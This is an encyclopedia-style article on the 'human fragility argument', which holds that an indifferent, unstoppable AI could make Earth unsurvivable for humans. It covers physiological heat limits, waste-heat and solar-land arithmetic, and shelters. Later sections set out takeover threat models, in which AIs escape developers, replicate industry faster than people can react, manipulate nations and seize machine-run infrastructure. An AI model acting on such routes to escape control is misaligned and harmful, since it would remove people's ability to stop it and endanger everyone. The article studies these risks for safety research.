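# Would a powerful AI leave the Earth fit for humans? The human fragility argument and its critics

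## The argument and its terms

The human fragility argument is about how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. People can live only under rather special physical conditions, while machines can work under a much wider range. An AI that could remake the Earth, and had no built-in reason to keep it fit for people, would therefore probably make it unfit. This could happen even if neither the AI nor anyone who built it wanted humans dead. Critch and Krueger (2020) named the argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, though the idea is some twenty years older.

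An AI might run a very large industry of mines, smelters, power stations and factories that build more factories. Its job is to produce output, and its goals do not mention the air, so it has no reason either to keep the air breathable or to foul it. If one way of refining a metal releases a poisonous gas and a cleaner way costs one per cent more, the AI picks the cheaper way, at this plant and at every later one. It may know what the gas does to lungs, but its goals give it no reason to act on that knowledge. At the scale of one plant this is ordinary pollution, and people deal with it by complaining, suing, regulating and, as a last resort, cutting the power. The argument concerns an AI that works at the scale of the planet, when none of those remedies is available any longer.

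### Prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI of that kind *prepotent*. Their definition requires that deploying the system would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It also requires that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that it should stop. Steering the change in another direction does not count as stopping it. The "system" can be one machine or many with different owners, and it can become prepotent after its release.

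An AI can easily satisfy the first clause without the second. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch imagined an AI that sells very cheap solar panels door to door until fossil fuels are obsolete and states depend much less on each other for energy. That would be a huge change, but people could stop it if everybody agreed not to answer the door.

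The more familiar word for a dangerously powerful AI is "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger avoid the word because an AI could be dangerous without being that capable. A virus can destroy a large organism as a side effect of copying itself, and it only has to overcome the immune system to do so. By analogy, an AI might become prepotent through any one of three abilities: doing science and engineering without human help, copying itself faster than people can react, or persuading nations to give up control. They also noted that Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to assume an AI that behaves more or less like a rational agent, and they wanted to rely on that assumption as little as possible. In the Future of Life Institute interview,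 Critch said he also avoided the word for a practical reason, because he did not want people to put off work on extinction risk until superintelligence arrived.

The definition has a price. Since it includes "unstoppable", anyone who reasons from a prepotent AI has already granted something that many sceptics dispute.

A prepotent AI can be benign. Critch's example is an AI that unstoppably builds infrastructure for everyone's health and education. An AI is *unsurvivable* if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot live. Critch explained that if an AI becomes unsurvivable in 2085, humanity is doomed from that year, however long extinction takes. The term does not cover an extinction that people could have prevented at every step but never did.

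Critch and Krueger's report mostly uses "misaligned prepotent AI" for the same thing, because some early readers preferred that term. Critch thought "unsurvivable" was the better word, since drawing the line for "misaligned" at extinction is already a value judgement. Their definition leaves open whether, if system A builds system B and B ruins the Earth, A has "brought about" the ruin.

### Goals, and an AI indifferent to people

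Most versions of the argument also refer to final and instrumental goals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For an AI built to calculate the digits of pi, calculating the digits is the final goal, and getting electricity and processors is instrumental. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses about such goals. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very capable AI need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, serve so many different final goals that many agents are likely to pursue them.

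An indifferent AI is one whose final goals give no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. The industrial AI above and the pi calculator are both indifferent. An indifferent AI may still treat people well for a time, because they may be useful to it. But Bostrom warned against relying on that, because the pi calculator would stop behaving well once it could get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

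### The four premises

With these terms the argument can take the following form.

1. Humans can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions, the survivable range. Oxygen, liquid water, temperature, air pressure, radiation and digestible food all have to stay within limits at the same time.
2. An AI could push the Earth out of the survivable range, and no group of humans could stop it.
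3. Pursuing most final goals hard enough would push the Earth out of that range.
4. The AI's goals will not fall among the exceptions unless someone makes sure that they do.

The conclusion is that if someone deploys an AI with the power described in premise 2 without any effort to make it safe for humans, it would probably make the Earth unsurvivable. This becomes a forecast only by adding the claim that someone will deploy such an AI in this way. Critch and Krueger said that arguing that extinction is likely was not their main aim.

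Critch and Krueger's own wording is shorter and leaves out goals. It begins, "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity." They infer that a prepotent AI deployed with no safety effort would likely realise one of those states, much as an arbitrary planet would likely be deadly. This inference is the weak point, because the Earth starts out in a survivable state and the argument needs some reason to think that an AI would move it far enough away. Critch and Krueger give two reasons. Many changes that are harmless at first would break one of the conditions people need if they compounded for long enough, and although any particular path to an unsurvivable state is unlikely, there are many such paths. Premises 3 and 4 give a different reason, based on the AI's goals.

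Two further sentences of the original thesis get less attention than they deserve. More and better coordinated effort would lower the risk, and without a rigorous theory of global human safety it is hard to know how large the risk is or how much of it the effort would remove. Some notation helps. Write P for the event that someone deploys a prepotent AI, U for the event that someone deploys an unsurvivable one, and e for the amount of safety effort. An AI that humanity cannot survive is also one that humanity cannot stop, so U never happens without P, and

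Pr(U) = Pr(P) × Pr(U | P, e).

The human fragility argument concerns only the second factor. The claim is that this factor is high when e is zero and falls as e grows. How fast it falls is unknown, and Critch and Krueger declined to estimate it. They mention Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which catastrophic failure is the default in complex, tightly coupled systems, but also research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Critch went further in the Future of Life Institute interview, saying he thought almost every prepotent AI that people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable. He compared the safe futures to a keyhole, but added that he might be the one who was confused and that the problem might be easy.

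### Which premise an objector denies

In 2016 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of statements about dangerous AI and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) answered point by point, and granted that AIs are not "automatically nice". It is useful to go through the four premises in the same way, because critics who reject the conclusion often do so for different reasons.

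Premise 1 has the fewest opponents. Someone might object that survivors could live in shelters on a ruined Earth, since people already live under the sea and in orbit. But they would need machines to maintain the shelters, and an unstoppable AI would have to leave those machines alone. A stranger objection relies on a broader definition of "human". If digital emulations of human minds count, humanity could tolerate bad air as machines do. Critch and Krueger noted this question but did not pursue it.

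Many objections are to premise 2. Critics who raise them argue that no AI will get that much power over the physical world, because people will notice and switch it off, building things will take too long, or other AIs will hold it in check. These critics can accept all of the original thesis, since it only describes what a prepotent AI would do. In the notation above, they claim that Pr(P) is tiny.

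Some critics of premise 3 say that "most goals" has no definite meaning without a measure, a rule that assigns weights to the possible goals. Others accept the phrase but think that many goals are modest, or that an AI could achieve its goals nearly as well while leaving the Earth fit for people. Another objection to premise 3 is that an indifferent AI would keep humans around because they are useful.

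Those who deny premise 4 reply that developers choose and train their systems rather than leaving an AI's goals to chance, and that hardly any customer wants a product that would cause human extinction. If ordinary development is enough to keep AI safe for humans, the condition "unless someone makes sure" is met without special effort. Critch partly agrees: in the Future of Life Institute interview, he expected commercial incentives to solve most of the problem of getting a single AI to serve a single customer, but he worried more about harms from many systems together, for which no company is accountable. One could also deny premise 4 by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out ethics for itself, but this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

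### Where the idea came from

That last objection is about as old as the argument. In a mailing-list exchange with Bostrom, Billy Brown wrote that he could not see a superintelligence concerning itself with anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not. If the machine would be even slightly better off with those atoms, he argued, everyone could die, unless people had made sure beforehand that it would act ethically. Brown replied, in a message headed *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), that a superintelligence would invent its own ethics long before it counted as superintelligent. Bostrom's message already contains most of the later argument, including the claim that a tiny gain would be reason enough to kill and the condition about ethics that became premise 4.

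In a famous line from his chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Taken literally, this line is about human bodies as raw material. The human fragility argument doesn't require the AI to want those atoms, since an AI with no use for human bodies could still ruin the air around them.

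Premise 3 draws most on the work of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The published version (Omohundro, 2008) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that, without careful design, would acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

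Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI with "human-indifferent" preferences that might lose a fight with humanity than in a very powerful one. The weaker AI has less chance of gaining by aggression and more reason to cooperate. This links premise 3 to premise 2, because the danger of indifference depends on how sure the AI can be of winning.

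Bostrom's 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the reasoning about goals its standard form. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark observed that a fully defined final goal would have to specify how all the particles in the Universe should be arranged, and that the vast majority of possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or people. Humans, he wrote, are a historical accident and do not appear to be the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with a rigorously defined goal could achieve it better by eliminating them. He also doubted that an AI would keep a friendly goal as it came to understand itself, much as people use contraceptives to get around the "goal" for which evolution shaped them. If he is right, ensuring that an AI has the right goals at the start is not enough for premise 4.

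Tegmark wrote about arrangements of the cosmos at the end of time. Critch and Krueger applied the idea to Earth and to conditions that physiologists can measure, and they took human extinction as the outcome to avoid.

### Three other claims

That choice of outcome separates the argument from a more common one, that a good future is hard to specify. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, for instance, Prinzing starts from the worry that most final goals one could give an AI allow "perverse instantiations", outcomes that satisfy the goal as stated but that nobody wanted. An AI with the goal of making people happy might keep everyone permanently drugged, which would be a terrible future, but one in which everyone is alive. On almost any definition of benefit, an AI that benefits all of humanity must leave humanity able to avoid extinction, but an AI can do that without benefiting all of humanity.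 So evidence that human values are complicated and hard to write down does not by itself show that survival is hard to secure.

The lower bar is also easier to agree on. Bostrom uses "existential risk" for anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, so the term covers lasting misery as well as extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a 2020 commentary, endorses Critch's narrower usage because people can argue forever about which futures are as bad as extinction, but much less about what extinction is. One drawback, which the interviewer raised with Critch, is that the narrower usage counts some futures worse than extinction as survivable.

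A second neighbouring claim is that an AI would kill humans because they are rivals who might switch it off. In the human fragility argument, the deaths are a side effect rather than a means to an end, so the argument would apply even to an AI that had nothing to fear from anyone.

The third is that people would use AI to kill. Critch and Krueger describe five types of ways unsurvivable AI might come into use: no single team is responsible for it, a team doesn't see how powerful its system is, a team doesn't see that its system is misaligned, the system gets out without its developers' permission, or the developers knowingly release it. An attempt at mass murder by an AI's developers would belong to the last type, but the human fragility argument is just as much about the other four, in which everyone involved may have meant well.

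## The physical conditions humans need, and what would break them

Premise 1 is that the survivable range is narrow, but Critch and Krueger put no numbers on it. The range depends on who has to survive. A fairly small change in conditions can kill an unprotected person outdoors. It takes a bigger change to end the food supply of eight billion people, and a much bigger one to kill every member of a species that can build shelters. The human fragility argument is about extinction, but most available measurements are about unprotected people.

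### Heat

Climate change has led physiologists to test directly how much heat the human body can tolerate. A body at rest produces roughly 100 watts of heat, which it has to shed. In hot air it does so almost entirely by sweating, and sweat cools the skin only when it evaporates. The wet-bulb temperature, which a thermometer shows when a wet cloth covers its bulb, is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool something in the surrounding air. Skin is usually at about 35 °C. If the wet-bulb temperature is also 35 °C, the body cannot lose heat and warms up until it fails.

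In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C as the limit of survival. This limit is for ideal circumstances. Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023) point out in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* that it assumes a healthy person of average size who is used to heat and sits naked and still in the shade.

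People lose control of their body temperature well before that. Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought* describes an experiment in which 24 people aged 18 to 34 each swallowed a small radio thermometer, then cycled or walked slowly in a chamber while researchers raised the heat or humidity. Their core temperatures stopped holding steady at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31 °C in humid air and 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air.

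A person who loses heat balance can still take hours to reach heat stroke. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found the wet-bulb temperature above which each of 12 volunteers lost heat balance, about 32.3 °C on average. They then brought the volunteers back for sessions of up to nine hours slightly above and slightly below that limit. At 33.7 °C, core temperature rose continuously, at a rate that would have led to heat stroke within about 10 hours. At 30.9 °C it also rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. In the hotter session, the air was at 42 °C and 57% humidity, and many of the volunteers could not finish, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*.

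Nobody can run such an experiment until the subject dies, so the lethal limits come from models. Vanos and colleagues use a core temperature of 43 °C, which is almost always fatal, as the threshold for death. In their model, a healthy young adult resting in the shade dies within six hours at an air temperature of 43.3 °C if the relative humidity is 50%, and at 53.2 °C if it is 10%. For people over 65, the limit at 10% humidity falls to 46.4 °C because they sweat less. At 50% humidity, *How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) puts a young adult's limit at about 26 °C for comfort, 39.5 °C for heat balance and 43.3 °C for survival.

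Not every model gives a lower limit. *HomoTherm* compares four, and three put the limit of survival above 37 °C wet-bulb. The fourth gives the familiar 35 °C because it assumes the skin stays at that temperature, but a real body's skin and core warm up, which allows it to keep losing heat a little longer. However, *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died of heat in Europe in 2003 and in Russia in 2010 at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. Those deaths matter a great deal for public health, but they have little bearing on premise 1 because a species survives if some of its members do. The relevant limit is therefore the one for the most heat-tolerant people in the coolest places.

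When heat becomes lethal depends more on place than on the choice of climate model. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, argues that no single number marks the limit of human tolerance, because sun, wind, water and activity all change how much heat a person gains and can lose. He also calls the global mean temperature a poor measure of anyone's exposure. Sherwood and Huber estimated that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C before a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C occurred somewhere every year. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that fuller climate models have since put the figure at 3 to 4 °C for parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia. Even then, the lethal hours would be confined to particular regions, and most of the Earth's surface would stay below the limit.

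### People and machines compared

Official limits for air are much stricter than the limits of survival. US workplace rules treat air with less than 19.5% oxygen as deficient. Yet tens of thousands of people live in La Rinconada, a mining town in Peru about 5,100 metres up, where each breath contains little more than half the oxygen it would at sea level. Carbon dioxide makes up about 0.04% of outdoor air. US workplace rules allow an average of 0.5% over a working day, and US health officials consider 4% immediately dangerous.

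People and machines differ most in how much radiation they can withstand. Without medical care, a dose of about 4 gray (joules of radiation energy per kilogram) within a short time kills roughly half of the people who receive it. Electronics behind a millimetre of aluminium receive about 100 gray on a three-year mission in a low polar orbit, according to *Small Magnetic Sensors for Space Applications*, and engineers can build electronics that withstand far more. *A Soft-Error-Tolerant SAR ADC with Dual-Capacitor Sample-and-Hold Control for Sensor Systems* describes a chip for converting analogue signals to digital ones that stayed accurate through 105,000 gray in six hours, about 26,000 times the dose that kills half of people. *High-Specific Power Flexible Photovoltaics from Large-Area MoS2 for Space Applications* reports that experimental solar cells with no protective covering lost no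 voltage after radiation equivalent to 150 years in low orbit.

Machines also tolerate heat better than humans do. *Evaluation of Microlenses, Color Filters, and Polarizing Filters in CIS* reports that image sensors for spacecraft had no major loss of sensitivity to light after 2,000 hours at 125 °C, and neither did others after 500 cycles between −55 and 125 °C. The Soviet lander Venera 13 worked in the more extreme heat on the surface of Venus in 1982, but only for about two hours.

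| Condition | Unprotected person | Machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | Dies within about 6 hours at 43 °C and 50% humidity, or 53 °C and 10% humidity (young adult at rest, modelled) | Months at 125 °C for some space parts; about two hours at roughly 460 °C on Venus |
| Oxygen | Can live permanently on about half the sea-level amount, but not on much less | Need none, and it corrodes many metals |
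| Carbon dioxide | 4% of the air is immediately dangerous | Rovers work on Mars, where it makes up about 95% of the air |
| Pressure | Body fluids boil below about 6% of sea-level pressure | From the vacuum of orbit to about 1,100 atmospheres on the deepest sea floor |
| Radiation | About 4 gray in a short time kills half | About 100 gray on a routine mission; 105,000 gray for a hardened chip |
| Water | Death within days without it | Mainly for cooling and manufacture |
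| Food | Death within one to three months without it | Need electricity instead |

The table makes machines look somewhat tougher than they are, because it lists parts that engineers specially hardened. *Total Ionizing Dose Effect Simulation Study on 130 nm CMOS Processor* notes that accumulated radiation remains a key limit on working life even for these parts. Chip factories are also far more delicate than chips. They need very pure water, filtered air and a steady temperature, so a machine economy that has to produce its own replacements tolerates a narrower range of conditions than its toughest components do. But it can maintain those conditions inside a building. People can live indoors too, but they still depend on an enormous area of outdoor land for their food.

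The informal essay *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* makes the stronger claim that machines would need surroundings deadly to living things. Its reasons are that making silicon hardware takes reactions at 500 to 3,000 °C, the hardware runs better in the cold, and oxygen causes rust. The essay gives no measurements, and its conclusion does not follow, because a wall can contain a furnace's heat and paint stops rust. Steelworks melt iron at over 1,500 °C in the middle of towns. However, the energy a factory uses eventually leaves it as waste heat, which no wall can hold in forever.

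### How much industry would overheat the Earth

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, whatever it does on the way. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out the consequences for a planet whose energy use keeps growing. Over time the Earth has to radiate away as much energy as it takes in, and by the Stefan-Boltzmann law the radiation from a warm surface grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Suppose the Earth absorbs sunlight at a rate F and industry adds new heat at a rate Q. The temperature then rises from T₀ to T, where

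T / T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^(1/4).

Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, that is 340 watts per square metre, of which the Earth reflects about 30%. The Earth absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre, which comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

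An industry that released new heat equal to 10% of the absorbed sunlight would run at 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 600 times today's energy use, or just over nine doublings. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and the fourth root of 1.1 is 1.024, so the temperature would go up by 2.4%. The Earth radiates to space as if it were at about 255 K, and 2.4% of that is about 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam instead use the average surface temperature of 288 K, which is higher because of the greenhouse effect, and get nearly 7 °C.

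Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on another researcher's projection of waste heat from the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while a full climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. A cruder check suggests a larger gap. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and, on the usual central estimate, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. The industry in the example adds 24 watts per square metre, so linear scaling gives around 18 °C. Linear scaling is unreliable that far outside the range for which climate scientists use it, but the result suggests that 7 °C is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

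Balbi and Lingam use two levels of warming as markers, 6 °C and 42 °C. The lower comes from a modelling study in which rapid warming of that size was enough to make global biodiversity collapse. The higher is roughly where a "moist greenhouse" begins, in which a planet loses its water to space. They also discuss 12 °C, from Sherwood and Huber's work on heat stress, but prefer 6 °C because the 12 °C figure leaves out how species depend on one another. Solving the equation for all three levels, again without feedbacks, gives the following (arithmetic).

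| Surface warming | Expected effect | New heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 510 | 9.0 |
| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for humans and other placental mammals | 18% | 1,050 | 10.0 |
| 42 °C | Loss of the planet's water | 72% | 4,300 | 12.1 |

A 6 °C rise would be a disaster that many people could live through, and a 42 °C rise would eventually end nearly all life on the surface, but only three doublings of energy use separate them. Balbi and Lingam give 2% a year as the average growth rate for the industrial era. At that rate, energy use doubles every 35 years and would reach the level for the 6 °C rise in a little over 300 years and the level for the 42 °C rise in about 420. If an AI-run industry doubled its energy use faster, both times would shorten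 in proportion. This is the best physical case for premise 1, since an industry that keeps growing would not stay for long in the range where people suffer but survive.

Machines would have some reason to stop heating the Earth, since computers run better in the cold, but the effect on them would be small at first. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information is proportional to absolute temperature, so 7 °C of warming raises it by only 2.4%. Practical cooling costs would rise by more than that, and at some point it would make more sense to put new industry somewhere other than the Earth's surface, but people might die before then.

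Other conditions are much harder to shift than temperature. The air holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen, and burning fuel releases roughly 13 million joules for each kilogram of oxygen it uses. Producing all of today's energy by burning fuel would use about one part in 24,000 of the oxygen each year, and fossil fuels would run out long before the oxygen did. Critch and Krueger base some of their confidence on the number of separate conditions people need, any one of which could fail. But that number adds less support to their argument if most of the conditions would fail only after industry had grown enough to overheat the planet. Poisons are an exception, because small amounts can be deadly, but an AI would still have to spread them across the whole world.

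### Solar power, land and light

The waste-heat calculation works for energy that would otherwise have stayed in coal, uranium or fusion fuel, but not for sunlight that the ground was already absorbing. A solar panel on dark soil turns some of the light into electricity, which later becomes heat somewhere else, so the planet's total heating hardly changes.

Solar panels still add heat because they are dark and absorb some light that the ground beneath them would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, on a planet that reflects 30% of its light, would add only 30% as much heat as the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy. The effect depends heavily on where the panels are. They add almost no heat over the sea, which is already dark. Pale desert sand can reflect a third of the light, and real panels turn only about a fifth of it into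 electricity, so panels there can add as much heat as the electricity they deliver and do little to avoid the heating problem.

Where solar power does avoid the heat, it still takes up land and light. To collect the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts in the worked example, perfectly efficient panels under a cloudless sky would have to cover about 7% of the Earth's surface, an area equal to a quarter of all land. At 20% efficiency, they would have to cover 35%, which is more than all the land on Earth (arithmetic).

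An industry running on sunlight might threaten the food supply by competing for farmland well before it overheated the planet. The world's cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering the same area would yield between 27 and 53 times today's energy use, depending on how much sunlight gets through the clouds. Energy use would reach that level after about five or six doublings, compared with nine in the overheating example.

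A sensible builder would probably start with the deserts, which are sunny, cheap and larger in total than the world's fields. But that would spare farmland for only a short time if the area under solar panels kept doubling. An industry that had filled half the deserts would fill the rest with its next doubling and need other land for the one after. Farmers can outbid a solar company today because people pay for food. An AI that gave no weight to human lives would value the same field for its sunlight, minerals or location.

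Solar collectors in space would not take up farmland, but they could heat or cool the Earth. Balbi and Lingam note that redirecting extra sunlight to the Earth's surface heats the planet in the same way as any other new energy source. Collectors that used their power in space would cool the planet if they were between the Earth and the Sun. If they blocked 10% of the sunlight, the same equation gives about 7 °C of cooling before feedbacks, somewhat more than the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate. Crops would also lose a tenth of their light.

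### From famine to extinction

A global failure of agriculture would kill people quickly. The world's grain stocks cover only about four months of normal use, so two failed harvests in a row would leave most people without enough to eat. It is less clear how much warming would cause this. Balbi and Lingam's 6 °C marker is based on a study of the collapse of wild ecosystems, and farmers can adapt in ways that wild species cannot, by moving crops, breeding new ones and watering them.

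The loss of the world's fields could kill almost everyone without causing extinction, because a few settlements could still feed themselves by growing food under electric lamps. A person needs about 110 watts of food energy. If 1 to 2% of the electricity ends up as food energy, which is a rough guess, each person needs 5 to 10 kilowatts of power. Feeding eight billion people would take two to four times all the energy humanity uses now, which is out of reach in an emergency. Feeding ten thousand people would take 50 to 100 megawatts, the output of one small power station.

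Extinction is harder to bring about than famine because every refuge has to fail. If the world warmed evenly by 12 °C, Helsinki would have about the same average temperature as Lisbon has today. In practice the far north warms more than the average, but it starts from very low temperatures. People survived the last ice age with stone tools, and modern people also have insulation and air conditioning. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* warns that a single heat threshold can overstate the danger because people already use technology to live in harsh climates. Heat alone would probably have to come close to the moist greenhouse to make the whole surface deadly, and even then people could survive indoors for a time.

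How long they could survive without outside industry is uncertain, and the few relevant cases are not encouraging. A nuclear submarine makes its own air and fresh water and can carry fuel for more than twenty years, but it stores food for only about three months. The International Space Station has been occupied continuously since November 2000, but cargo ships have resupplied it several times a year. In 1991 eight people shut themselves into Biosphere 2, a large sealed greenhouse in Arizona, for two years. They grew most of their own food, but oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14% within sixteen months, and the managers had to pump more in.

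Stored grain can last for decades, and a group with a reactor and a deep well could do better than any of these examples. Spare parts would probably be the problem. Pumps, seals, filters, lamps and control electronics all wear out, and a shelter that cannot make new ones has to live off its stock. A well-prepared shelter would probably last for years, or perhaps a few decades, though nobody has kept a sealed habitat going for even one generation. To last indefinitely, the survivors would need mines, chemical works and machine shops, and enough people to run them in a hostile environment.

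A few decades in a shelter would be long enough to outlast most disasters. After an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, the dust settles within years, and people can come out and plant crops. Shelters are therefore a strong reply to most claims about human extinction. They are a weaker reply here because nobody can stop or reverse the changes a prepotent AI makes, so the recovery people were waiting for might never come. If the air outside stayed deadly and the last pump broke after forty years, the AI would have been unsurvivable from the start, in Critch and Krueger's sense of the word.

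## Whether an AI could change the Earth beyond human control

Whether shelters would be enough depends on premise 2, that an AI could ruin the Earth and nobody could stop it. Critch's door-to-door solar panels are an example of a huge effect that people could still stop. An AI could also have little effect but be impossible to get rid of. The Conficker computer worm infected millions of machines from 2008 and was still turning up a decade later, but it hardly changed the physical world.

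People farm nearly half of the habitable land and have raised carbon dioxide in the air by about half. An AI-run economy as big as today's human one would plausibly meet Critch and Krueger's first condition, an impact at least as large as humanity's. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, uses "transformative AI" for roughly any AI that has an impact this large, whether or not people could stop it.

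But humans have survived every change they have made to the Earth, so extinction requires a much bigger change than the definition does. If waste heat were the cause, an industry would have to double in size many times without anyone stopping it.

### What the three routes require

Critch and Krueger call an AI technologically autonomous if it can outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. This is much harder than outperforming any one expert, and it includes getting things built as well as designing them. Such an AI might build a prepotent successor. It might also expand its own work in the physical world until people could no more resist it than wild animals can resist human industry. But an AI in a data centre can't affect the Earth until people or machines carry out its designs, and people, unlike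 wild animals, would at first control the power stations and nearly all of the machines.

Replication requires an AI to copy itself and use up physical resources faster than civilisation can intervene. Whether people can intervene in time depends on how the doubling time compares with their reaction time. Suppose it takes two months to notice a problem and agree on what to do. An industry that doubles every year grows by 12% in that time, while one that doubles every week grows about 400-fold. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. In Wiener's own example, which is much slower, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

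Something that copies itself quickly can still take a long time to change a planet. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of life at the time. Bacteria can divide within hours, but the change took many millions of years, partly because minerals and volcanic gases kept removing the oxygen.

The third ability is social acumen, which for Critch and Krueger means being able to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. They point out that one man's speeches and writings did much to bring about the Holocaust. An AI that took this route would need no robots at first, since people would do the work. But persuasion alone does not make an AI prepotent, because an AI that depended on willing helpers would lose them if everyone suddenly agreed to stop it. It would have to use its influence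 to take control of things that run without anyone's consent, such as power stations, factories and weapons that machines operate and guard.

All three routes therefore require the AI, at some point, to have an industry that can keep itself going and expand without human workers.

### Factories that build factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), two researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, give the most detailed public account of how such an industry might grow. *The industrial explosion* divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI instructs each human worker as well as the best expert could, which they estimate could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers. If AI did all the thinking and physical technology stayed as it is today, they estimate that robots and their factories could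 double about once a year. In the third, very small machines build with molecular precision and double in days or weeks.

A simple model shows where a figure like one year could come from. Let v be the value of the machines and buildings needed to produce one unit of output a year, s the share of output that goes into building more of them, and d the share that wears out each year. The growth rate g and the doubling time T are then

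g = s/v − d and T = ln 2 / g.

In today's world economy, s is roughly a quarter and v is roughly 3. If d is 5%, output grows about 3% a year and doubles in about 21 years. A fully automated industry could reinvest nearly everything because it would have no workers to pay. Running its machines day and night would lower v, though counting the robots that replace workers as capital would raise it. If s = 1, v = 1.25 and d = 10%, output grows 70% a year and doubles in one year. If v is 2.5 instead, doubling takes 2.3 years. These values are only illustrative, but they show that an annual doubling requires no exotic physics.

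It does need complete automation. In an ordinary economy, a second lathe is not much use without a second person to operate it, so growth in the number of machines soon runs into a shortage of workers. If robots can do every job, each round of investment supplies the workers as well. But the shortage returns if people still have to do a tenth of the jobs.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on US industry to reach a similar figure, concluding that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for even faster growth, with weekly doubling times, and the limits that natural resources would set. They also discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

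Some critics of Davidson and Hadshar think their estimates are too high, and others think they are too low. David Manheim objected that their estimate for AI-directed workers assumes that worker quality follows a normal distribution. If the best workers are many times better than average, bringing everyone up to their level would produce a larger gain. This estimate is probably the least important one for premise 2, because people could stop an economy that depends on human labor by refusing to work.

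An automated industry that doubled every year would also take years to have a large effect if it started small. Suppose it started with 1% of humanity's current energy use. It would need almost seven doublings to match current use, and about nine more to reach the level at which waste heat alone could warm the Earth by 6 °C. That would take almost sixteen years if nothing slowed it down.

The idea of a factory that copies itself is older than any of these estimates. In 1980 a NASA summer study outlined a lunar factory that has never been built. It would start with about 100 tonnes of equipment and copy itself from lunar soil in roughly a year, using conventional processes such as melting, casting and machining. Its designers expected to keep shipping a few per cent of the parts from Earth, because the most intricate ones were too hard to make on site.

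### The dispute over molecular machines

Some of the best-known extinction scenarios involve much faster machines, and many readers dismiss the whole argument because they do not believe such machines are possible. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of "assemblers", tiny devices that would build objects by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. Assemblers that could build more assemblers would multiply as bacteria do. An AI that had them would not need mines, ports or years of construction, and people might have only days to respond.

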